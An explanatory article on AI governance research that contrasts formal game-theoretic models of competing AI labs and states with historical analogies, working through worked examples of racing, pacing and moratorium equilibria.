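# Formal theory and historical reasoning in AI governance research

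## The two ways of reasoning and the question between them

AI governance refers both to how societies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence and to the study of how they do so. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2019) defined governance as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. He also gave the term a normative sense, a good set of such processes, which usually means an effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive one. A process can easily be governance in the first sense but not the second, since every company may obey a bad rule.

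Much of the field now concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, develop these systems. Labs are the first to govern their own systems, because they decide what to train, when to start, how much computing power to devote to safety work and who gets access. Governments can overrule those decisions by law, and regulators apply the law. Standards bodies write technical norms, and governments can bargain with one another through international organisations. Matthijs Maas's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* also lists chip suppliers, universities, civil society and the media among the actors with some influence over the outcome.

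In practice, the roles of government and companies overlap. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the accord commits the six companies to four layers of safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and does not address how fast labs develop AI. The companies therefore decide how far to honour an accord that the government endorsed.

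A theory of these actors might be used to explain what they did, predict what they will do, or advise someone on what to do about it. An explanation of the accord would cover why six companies accepted audits and left out the speed of development. A prediction would say whether the labs will develop more slowly than they would have without it. Advice would name a clause worth adding. A theory can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. A historian may explain the signing convincingly without having been able to foresee it, and a forecaster who extends a trend line may be right without explaining anything. Advice is probably the hardest, because it requires a claim about the effects of a rule that nobody has tried. In the abstract for *Governing the AI Revolution*, a CISAC talk at Stanford, Dafoe listed what any such theory has to supply: who the relevant actors are, what their interests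 are, what they can do, and how they could overcome the conflicts they are likely to face.

### Will rivals follow a lab that slows down?

The two methods can be compared fairly on the question of whether a lab's rivals will slow down if it does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe both possibilities in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. But rivals who share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome sometimes restrain each other, a point Fudenberg and Koh take from Thomas Schelling's 1960 work on strategy.

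Two leading labs provided an example in late 2026. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. A few hours later, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the heads of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business report on the two statements, says OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September, which had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The report doesn't mention any new delay at OpenAI.

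It is hard to say whether that counts as following. UA.News reported that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and that this would make up some of the lost time. OpenAI could point to a pause of its own, but it came earlier. The answer depends on what slowing means (one postponed training run, or a lower pace overall) and what following means (a matching delay, or a public endorsement). Amodei does not rely on imitation. He called voluntary measures insufficient and asked for federal law, arguing that only law would secure widespread compliance.

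A rival may also slow down without choosing to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are about six to seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from American models or reuse methods that American labs had already proven. If these rough estimates are right, an American slowdown would leave Chinese labs with less to learn from and reuse, so the American lead might shrink less than many people expect.

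A modeller would start by simplifying. Fudenberg and Koh include only two firms. At every moment each firm picks a speed from zero (a pause) to one (racing), and its capability is the running total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional readiness, rises at a fixed rate that neither firm controls. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until then, a firm earns more the further it has advanced and less the further its rival has. Pacing here means holding development to the speed at which safety advances. The loose question about following can now be stated precisely as which speed brings the rival the highest expected profit, given what the leader does now and will do later. The modeller solves for that speed, then changes the assumptions one at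 a time to see when the answer changes.

A historian would start from an episode in which a competitor held back, or offered to. One precedent in Maas's review *Advanced AI Governance* is the joint moon expedition that John F. Kennedy proposed to the Soviet Union at the United Nations General Assembly in 1963. According to the review, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was eager to accept. Then Kennedy was assassinated, the Soviets distrusted similar offers from the Johnson administration, and Khrushchev lost office in 1964. The historian would want to know what each side could see of the other's programme, whom its leaders trusted, and whether cost alone might have slowed the race anyway. The historian argues from letters and minutes rather than payoffs, and may find causes that a modeller would have left out at the start, such as the trust between two particular men. But archives can't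 establish what would have happened had Kennedy lived.

### Terms used on each side

A *formal model*, or formal theory, is a set of stated assumptions about actors, choices, information and payoffs from which conclusions follow mathematically; the two firms and their safety threshold make up one. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no actor gains by departing alone. Suppose that two labs each earn 8 if both pace and 4 if both race, and that a lab which races while its rival paces earns 10 and leaves the rival 2. Both racing is an equilibrium, because a lab that slows alone drops from 4 to 2. Both pacing is not, because either lab can move from 8 to 10 by speeding up. Now let the danger of a disaster cut that 10 to 7. Both pacing becomes an equilibrium, both racing remains one, and the definition alone no longer tells which of the two the labs will reach. (The numbers are invented,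 but much of the formal work turns on whether the real situation resembles the first version or the second.)

*Hazard* is the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the probability of a disaster is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard in later months applies only if the earlier months passed without a disaster.

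*Calibration* means choosing a model's numbers so that it reproduces observed or assumed facts. Gan chooses his numbers so that labs at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe on the way. Both targets come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, and Gan warns that his numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Calibrating the model to a scenario makes it consistent with that scenario but gives no evidence that the scenario is right.

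On the historical side, a *historical case* is a past episode, such as the moon offer, that a researcher studies in detail to learn what caused its outcome. An *analogy* is an inference that two things alike in some respects are alike in another. For example, someone might observe that AI, like nuclear technology, is powerful and dangerous, and conclude that an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could control it. In a second review, *AI is Like…*, Maas surveyed 55 analogies for AI and pointed out that comparisons with such agencies carry tacit assumptions about which of AI's problems need global governance and whether anyone could set up the new body.

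A *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone groups with a new case in order to predict it. People can agree on the class and still make very different predictions. *Advanced AI Governance* gives the time from invention to widespread use as 80 years for the steam engine, 40 for electricity and 20 for information technology. If AI belongs with these three, averaging the figures gives an estimate of nearly 50 years, while continuing the halving gives 10.

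*Transfer* means that a pattern found in one technology also holds for another. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that electricity existed before manufacturers redesigned their factories around distributed electric motors, and that AI "is likely to follow the same pattern". This claim needs a reason to think that the same cause, the slow reorganisation of work, is operating again. As a reason, the article cites a finding from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that generative AI accounted for only 5.7 percent of working hours by August 2025. That is evidence about the businesses that buy AI. It is a separate question whether a pattern also transfers to the labs that build it, and to how they respond when a competitor pauses.

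### Where the two lines of work began

Both ways of reasoning have only recently been applied to AI. The modelling work goes back to October 2013, when *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) described teams that skimp on safety to finish first. Five years later, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), from the same Oxford institute, set out a research agenda for the field. GovAI, the Oxford centre that Dafoe directed, still described the field as "in its infancy" in its annual report for that year (GovAI, 2018).

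The agenda divides the field into three clusters of research, which Dafoe compares to parts of planning a new city. Research on the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel, research on AI politics is like studying what developers, residents and businesses each want and how they might harm one another, and research on ideal governance is like drawing up the master plan. The second cluster, AI politics, includes both formal models and history. Dafoe asked researchers to "integrate and develop models of technology/arms races" and to find out which of their predictions are robust. He suggested testing the plausible claim that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is smaller. He also listed the nuclear arms race, patent races, industrialisation, electrification and computerisation as precedents, and asked in what ways each fails as an analogy, so the agenda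 included the main objection to historical reasoning from the start.

Few researchers since then have kept strictly to one method. Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* lists lessons from models and war games in one section and lessons from history in the next. Fudenberg and Koh count the 2018 agenda among the works that analyse AI competition without formal models, yet some of Dafoe's conjectures in it are close to being formal models. He expected cooperation between states to be more likely when each can verify the other's compliance easily and quickly, and when a state loses little if the other cheats, for instance because building the forbidden capability would take the cheater a long time. A game theorist could write those conditions as parameters, and an arms-control historian would recognise them from treaties.

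### Three views of how to answer

Some researchers think the field should proceed by building explicit theory. Anyone who claims that rivals will press ahead is already relying on a model, and writing it down shows which assumption the conclusion depends on. Theory can also address situations without precedent, and researchers can produce it quickly. Fudenberg and Koh dated their paper September 24, 2026, the same month as Amodei's first essay calling for pacing, and Gan had added the September accord to his model by November. A defender can answer the complaint that politics is too chaotic for theory by pointing out that the paths of the planets looked arbitrary until Kepler. The weak point is the assumptions, some of which modellers choose for convenience. Fudenberg and Koh, for example, say they picked their profit function to simplify the analysis.

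Others would reason from cases. A past episode shows what people did under pressure, including the mistakes and loyalties that a profit-maximising firm in a model does not have. Policymakers also find precedents attractive because they save work. The political scientist Julia Morse made this point in the abstract of her talk *Back to the future?* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). She wrote that people who fear an arms race borrow from nuclear institutions, while people who worry about uncertainty want a scientific panel like the one on climate change, and each gets an easy template. But every such body grew out of its own political opportunities and constraints, and many of these "map uneasily" onto AI. She concluded that borrowing needs a framework for deciding if, when and how to do it.

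The third view is that neither method can be trusted, because AI changes too fast and differs too much from what came before. Dafoe himself allowed that advanced AI might change the problem of global governance so much that earlier insights lose relevance, and Maas expected *Advanced AI Governance* to be out of date before long. The events of autumn 2026 support this view. Between September and the end of November, OpenAI paused its strongest models, six companies signed an accord, and Anthropic sold shares to the public and then postponed a training run. A study based on facts from August would have missed all of this. A sceptic might sensibly prefer arrangements that work however rivals would have responded, such as a law that binds every lab, but a national law binds only the labs within its reach, so lawmakers still have to guess what foreign labs will do. A board voting on a six-week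 delay has to make similar guesses. If it rejects both explicit models and careful precedents, it will still act on assumptions about its rivals, probably ones that nobody has examined.

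## How a formal theory of competing labs is built

Unexamined assumptions about how rivals will react form what Epstein (2008) called an implicit model. Nobody has tested whether the assumptions are consistent or worked out what follows from them. *Why Model?*, his lecture to people who build computer simulations of societies, argues that the only choice is whether to write the model down.

Hunter Ash, who describes himself as very far from the AI safety camp, claimed online that rivals can't deter one another from building superhuman AI the way nuclear powers deter one another from firing, unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, examines this argument by assigning payoffs to the possible outcomes. Suppose that winning the race with a controllable AI is worth W, that doom is a loss of D, and that the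 winner loses control of its AI with probability p. If neither side builds, both get zero. A side that builds alone gains W with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, so building alone is worse than holding back once p exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 50 percent only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, and it falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad.

Below that figure, the race is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. Above it, the race is a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual building are both equilibria. The formula doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, although much of Ash's argument rests on the fear of losing. His 50 percent also relied on an assumption he hadn't stated, though he may still be right that no treaty is possible.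 Readers who disagree with the post's assumptions can change them and see what follows.

Modellers defend formal theory mainly on the grounds that other people can repeat the derivation and vary the numbers to find out which of them matter. Epstein adds that researchers often have a theory before they have data and use it to decide what to look for, as they did with Maxwell's equations and radio waves. A model also doesn't need a precedent. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) recalls that strategists used game theory in the early development of nuclear weapons, and proposes using it on AI in the same way. But a conclusion can follow logically from false assumptions. Epstein concedes that all the best models are, strictly speaking, wrong, but defends them as "fruitfully wrong", just as a simple epidemic model is wrong about every particular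 outbreak but explains why epidemics have thresholds.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

The model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013 is small enough to illustrate every step of building a formal theory. A modeller has to decide who the actors are, what they can choose, what they know and what they want before calculating what they will do.

In the model, n teams each try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and some maximum μ. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, because the teams then differ widely in skill, but cutting corners decides it when μ is small.

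Each team chooses only a safety level s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability c minus s, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.5 scores 0.1, so it loses to a less able team with capability 0.4 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.2.

In the simplest version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

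The winner's AI works with probability s, which depends only on the winner's precautions, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

To find the equilibrium, suppose that all teams have chosen the same safety level s and that one of them considers trimming its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n, so the cost is ε/n. As long as the gain exceeds the cost, everyone keeps trimming. Trimming stops paying when the two are equal, at

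s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if μ is at least en. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could arrive there gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others.

With μ = 1 and enmity at its maximum, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5 for two teams and a 50 percent probability of disaster. For five teams, the safety level is 0.2 and the probability is 80 percent. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster by cutting corners, while the advantage it gains from cutting them stays the same. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the probability of disaster drops to zero, while for five teams it drops to 60 percent. Since the number of teams (n) and enmity (e) enter the formula only as a product, four teams with an enmity of 0.5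 are exactly as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that merging projects, sharing discoveries and building trust would all reduce the danger.

The result on enmity holds in every version of the model, but the result on the number of teams has an exception. If each team knows only its own capability, only the less able teams take risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that one of them wins. With enmity at 0.5 and μ = 6, the formula gives a probability of disaster of 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. When μ is 1, five teams are again more dangerous than two, at 72 percent against 56. So whether the common advice to have fewer competitors is sound depends on how much skill matters and on what the teams know. The paper's most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can raise the danger.

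These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or e. Armstrong and colleagues list refinements they left out, such as unequal enmities, uncertain safety levels and a process that unfolds over time. The last matters most for judging whether rivals will follow a lab that slows down. In their model each team sets its safety level once, and no team can respond after seeing a rival slow down.

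### Two firms and a moving threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms observe and respond to each other at every moment. The safety threshold rises at a speed g below one, so a firm moving at full speed eventually passes it. The hazard depends only on how far the leading firm is above the threshold.

A firm that pauses above the threshold still has the systems it built, and these continue to generate risk until safety catches up. Economists call this "state risk", the risk of being at a certain level of capability, as opposed to the risk of moving to a new one.

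A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB). The parameter α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how much its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Because development itself costs nothing, a firm's only reasons to slow down are the danger and the effect that slowing has on its rival.

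They then examine two patterns of behaviour. Under the racing profile, both firms go at full speed from every position. Under the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other on the threshold move up with it at speed g. If one is ahead, the firm behind races to catch up, while the leader picks the best moment to stop and wait for it. A laggard running at full speed is therefore compatible with pacing. If the model applied to American and Chinese labs, as Fudenberg and Koh think it might, a Chinese lab that sped up during an American pause wouldn't have shown that pacing had failed, because the test would come only when it drew level.

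A pair of strategies is an equilibrium here only if neither firm could gain by changing its strategy at any position, including positions the firms would never reach if both kept to their strategies. This is called a Markov perfect equilibrium. "Markov" means that the strategies depend only on the current position, not on how the firms got there.

### The worked case

In the simplest version, the hazard jumps to a constant level h as soon as the leader crosses the threshold. To compare pacing with racing, one calculates the present value of each. A profit of 1 that grows at rate k forever, discounted at rate r, is worth 1/(r − k) today. A constant hazard reduces this to 1/(r − k + h). It works like extra discounting, because later profits arrive only if no disaster has come first.

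Fudenberg and Koh use r = 3, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 in one of their examples. If both firms pace, a firm's own progress adds 2 × 0.5 to its profit growth and its rival's progress subtracts 1 × 0.5, so profits grow at 0.5. There is no hazard, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40. If both race, profits grow at 2 − 1 = 1 but the hazard h applies, so racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + h) = 1/(2 + h).

| Hazard h | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
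|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.3125 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

Only the ratios between the rates matter, so the unusually high discount rate of 3 can be rescaled. Dividing every rate by 30 gives a discount rate of 10 percent a year and hazards of 1, 3 and 4 percent a year. On that scale, pacing is worth 12 years of today's profit, and racing is worth about 13, 10.3 and 9.4 years respectively.

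Theorem 1 of the paper locates the boundaries between the three regions. The lower one is at h = (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here, and the upper one at h = (1 − g)α, which is 1. (If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace h with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.)

The lower boundary is the point where pacing and racing are worth the same. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit growth rises from 0.5 to 1, but they also face the hazard. When the hazard is below 0.5, racing is worth more, and a firm can secure that value without the other's cooperation. Suppose both firms are level on the threshold and one decides to race forever. Its rival can't overtake it, so the racing firm sets the frontier and the hazard is the same as if both raced. The rival can at best stay level, so the racing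 firm earns at least as much as it would if both raced. At h = 0.3, racing guarantees a firm at least 0.435, which is more than the 0.40 it would get from pacing, so it will race.

Of the two equilibria, only racing exists in this region. Both firms prefer it to pacing, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Racing forever at a constant hazard makes disaster eventually certain, but the firms still prefer it because they give little weight to profits lost in the distant future. They count only their own lost profits as harm. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of the losses to society.

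The upper boundary is the point where a leader would slow down even though its rival never will. A leader on the threshold that drops from full speed to speed g while its rival keeps racing behind it gives up 0.5 units of capability per unit of time. Each unit is worth α = 2 in profit growth, so slowing lowers the leader's growth rate by 1. In return, the leader escapes the hazard for as long as it stays in front. If h is below 1, escaping the hazard isn't worth the lost growth, and racing is the best response to a rival that races. If h is above 1, the leader does better to slow down, so racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium. Even then, the firms won't necessarily pace from every starting position, as the next part shows.

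The distance between the two boundaries is (1 − g)β. When both firms slow down, each avoids some of the damage that the other's progress would have done to its profits. A firm that slows alone avoids none of this damage, so the danger must be greater to justify slowing. If rivals did each other no damage, β would be zero and the middle region would disappear.

### Why slowing down alone can fail

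At h = 0.9 pacing and racing are both equilibria, and both firms prefer pacing (0.40) to racing (0.345). Whether either firm can bring about the pacing equilibrium by slowing down depends on its position and on what its rival does next.

Suppose the firms are level on the threshold and one drops to speed g while the other keeps racing. The racer is now in front and above the threshold, so the hazard is still 0.9 for both firms, and slowing down has not made the slower one any safer. The slower firm's own progress adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to its profit growth and its rival's progress subtracts 1, so its profits stop growing. It ends up with 1/(3 + 0.9), or about 0.256, well below what it would get by racing.

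A leader is better placed, because only the leader can slow the frontier. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader has a capability of 0.20, which is on the threshold, and the follower has 0.10. If the leader moves at the speed of the threshold, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, and nobody is in danger until then. If the follower then moves at that speed too, the leader's slowdown is worth about 0.370 (from the formula in the paper's appendix). If the follower keeps racing, the leader has to race as well, and its slowdown is worth 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start.

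So the same slowdown is either clearly better or slightly worse than racing, depending on what the follower does when it draws level. A leader that expects the follower to race on will not slow down. Neither firm is reckless or mistaken about the danger, and each firm's expectation is correct given the other's. At h = 1.2 the leader's choice no longer depends on what it expects, because slowing down until the follower catches up raises its value from 0.3125 to about 0.322 even if the follower then races on.

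The timing of a slowdown matters too. Suppose the two firms are level but already above the threshold. They could pause until safety catches up and then pace, but during the pause they would still bear the hazard and their profits wouldn't grow. At h = 0.9 the pause is worth it only if it lasts less than about 0.12 units of time, which is three years and nine months on the annual scale. If safety is further behind than that, both firms race forever even under the pacing profile. At h = 1.2 there is still a limit, but it is higher. This is probably the paper's most uncomfortable result for anyone who expects labs to slow down once the danger becomes obvious.

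Fudenberg and Koh also allow strategies that depend on the past. For example, both firms might pace until either one departs from pacing, then race forever, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. It works if the threat to race is credible and pacing is worth at least as much as racing for both firms. The threat is credible as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, because racing is then a sensible response to racing. The second condition again gives the lower boundary of 0.5.

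In this model, whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing, pacing is one of the equilibria. The prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms want restraint but can't achieve it, doesn't arise. That dilemma depends on actors being unable to see and respond to each other's moves. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing does become harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while. If they can't, the obstacle is what each firm expects the other to do. This gives a lab's board a different problem, since a credible announcement can change expectations without changing anyone's payoffs.

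### Changing a parameter

After finding the equilibria, a modeller changes one number at a time to see how they move. If safety research speeds up, so that g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.3, where only racing was an equilibrium, pacing becomes possible. At 0.9, racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium. These changes occur because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth when the threshold moves faster. Fudenberg and Koh prove the general result that faster safety progress and a higher hazard both favour pacing.

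The effect of patience depends on the shape of the hazard. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate r doesn't appear in either boundary, and patient firms race under the same conditions as impatient ones. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, patience favours pacing, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater danger late in the race. The effect of safety research also depends on the shape of the hazard. With a constant hazard, both boundaries shrink towards zero as g approaches one, so almost any danger would be enough to rule out racing. With a hazard that rises in proportion to distance, they don't, and racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

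In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, more enmity always makes disaster more likely. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas for a constant hazard give a different result. Their closest equivalent to enmity is β, the damage that a rival's progress does. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, the lower boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the upper one stays at 1. Pacing becomes possible in more situations, because the firms gain less from racing side by side. The results differ because Armstrong's teams can only cut their own safety further, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can spare each other the damage by slowing down together. Fierce rivalry is not necessarily good for safety, since racing remains an equilibrium throughout the wider middle region, but the claim that rivalry makes AI dangerous depends on an assumption about whether rivals can respond to one another.

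The theorem also shows researchers what to measure, as Epstein would expect: how much a lab's profits rise with its own progress, how much they fall with a rival's, how fast safety research moves compared with a lab at full speed, and how large the hazard is. Labs' accounts might help researchers estimate the effects on profits, but nobody has a good way to measure the hazard.

### What the model leaves out

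Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning suggests that a third or fourth lab would make pacing harder, since the danger depends on the leading lab and a single racing lab is enough to expose all the others to it. In Gan's model of several labs, each races harder as their number grows, provided the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also studies a larger market, in which labs divide their resources between speed and safety.

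Fudenberg and Koh's firms can't choose this division. They can't speed up the threshold by spending more on safety research, even though a lab that pauses a training run could use the idle computers for it. The teams in the 2013 model can choose their safety level but can't pause. If a pause did speed up safety research, g would rise and pacing would become easier to sustain. But each firm would also benefit from safety research that the other paid for, so it might leave the spending to the other.

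The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard exactly and agree on it, whereas real labs are uncertain about it and disagree. Suppose one lab believes that the hazard is 0.3 and the other believes that it is 0.9. The first expects at least 0.435 from racing whatever the other does, so it races. The second would have preferred to pace, but at 0.9 the best response to a racing rival is to race, so one optimistic lab is enough to start a race. The theorem doesn't cover this case, but the result follows from the same arithmetic. It suggests that disagreement about the danger could do as much harm as indifference to it.

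Whether a firm can reverse its decision to stop matters a great deal. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which appeared two months before *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studies two firms that can stop only once and permanently. It also assumes that the danger comes from developing the technology and ends when development ends. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the technology past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will prefer to stop too once its competitor can never resume. One firm's restraint can fail to have this effect in the later model. The main reason seems to be that a firm that has only paused may start again, so its rival has something to fear from stopping.

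*Racing to Ruin* also drops the assumption that each firm is sure the other is rational. A firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria.

Finally, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* leaves governments out of its model. It examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without intervention, so nobody in the model can fine a firm, inspect it or order it to stop, and the only punishment for racing is that the other firm races too. Even a modest penalty could matter. At a hazard of 0.3, pacing fails because racing is worth 0.435 and pacing is worth 0.40. A levy of just over 8 percent on profits earned above the threshold would make pacing the better outcome for both firms, but the government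 collecting it would have to know where the threshold is.

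## Formal theories of states, regulators and market structure

Such a levy wouldn't slow a foreign rival. Models of competition between countries usually treat each country as one actor with one set of interests, much as Fudenberg and Koh treat each firm.

### Rival states

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model a race of this kind in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). Two states each want to be first to use a new technology, such as an autonomous weapon, to gain a decisive military or political advantage. Knowledge of the technology has three levels, and in every period each state has some chance of moving up one. A state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level two it can also deploy a weaker version, which is safer because the state understands it better. At level three the technology is safe. In a disaster, both states lose 1. If there is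 no disaster, the winner loses nothing and the other state loses e. Here e again stands for enmity and lies between 0 and 1, so each state would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

A state may still gamble on a weaker version of the technology. Suppose both states are at level two. If they wait until one of them masters the technology, each has an even chance of losing, so each has an expected loss of e/2, where e is the level of enmity. If one state tries the weaker version now, the attempt ends the race with probability p and causes a disaster with probability δ. The attempt reduces the state's expected loss from the race by pe/2 but adds an expected loss of δ from disaster, so the state waits only if pe/2 is no larger than δ. With δ at 1 percent and p at 12 percent, it waits when enmity is 0.1, because pe/2 is only 0.006, but goes ahead when enmity is 0.5, because pe/2 is then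 0.03.

The same trade-off explains why safety research can raise the danger. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version always carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. When the most powerful version's risk is above about 20 percent, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead at level two, and both use the weaker version if they draw level. When that risk falls below about 17 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. Research that cut the powerful version's risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore raise the risk of each attempt from 5 to 16 percent. Further cuts reduce the danger, because the states have no riskier version to switch to. This result depends on the states having a choice of versions. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have no such choice, and for them faster safety research only makes pacing easier.

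Dafoe's 2018 conjecture that a smaller margin makes a race more dangerous holds only under some conditions in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. A state at level one has only a risky version to deploy, whereas a state at level two could get the same performance more safely. If enmity is high and the less advanced technology works fairly well, the laggard deploys the risky version, and the danger falls when it catches up. If enmity is moderate or that technology works poorly, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up because it then has something worth deploying. An experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), found that participants who lagged were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, though people's behaviour in a laboratory game is weak evidence about governments.

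The laggard's gamble makes sense only because Stafford and colleagues assume that a state can win outright with the older technology. If the model is applied to American and Chinese labs, the danger of an American pause depends on what a system six months behind the best one can do.

They advise reducing enmity, since in this model more of it never makes a race safer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a related model of a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards for being first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is in a middle range.

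Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, say that any state would gain by breaking it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute this with a model in which two states choose once between racing and pausing. Racing makes a state faster, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of C, which can be larger than 1.

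Suppose W is 1, so the loser gets nothing, and the states are equally capable. If both pause, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. When capability largely decides the race, a state that races against a paused rival wins 82 percent of the time, so it expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is less than 0.5 if C exceeds about 1.6. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives the cost of disaster above which a state prefers to pause. In the lower two rows, one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time if both make the same choice.

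| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader | At any cost | 1.4 |
| Laggard | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When the harm from disaster is between 1.6 and 8.9, two equal states are in a stag hunt, and what each does depends on whether it trusts the other. A clear lead removes the problem of trust, but when the harm is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Above 3.6 both pause, and the leader does so whatever it expects of the laggard.

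These results depend heavily on what pausing means. In the payoff formula, a paused state can still win. If both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, and gets it safely, so the "moratorium" works more like slow and careful development than like a ban. Suppose instead that a paused state never gets superintelligence and that two paused states gain nothing. Racing against a paused rival is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which stays positive until C reaches 5.7, compared with 1.6 under the original formula. If the rival races, pausing no longer makes sense at any value of C, because the rival exposes both states to the same 15 percent risk.

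Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that several countries founded afterwards. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the appeals.) But the model depends on how damaging a disaster would be relative to the prize, and none of this evidence measures that. A government that founds a safety institute may also have come to value winning more.

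### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

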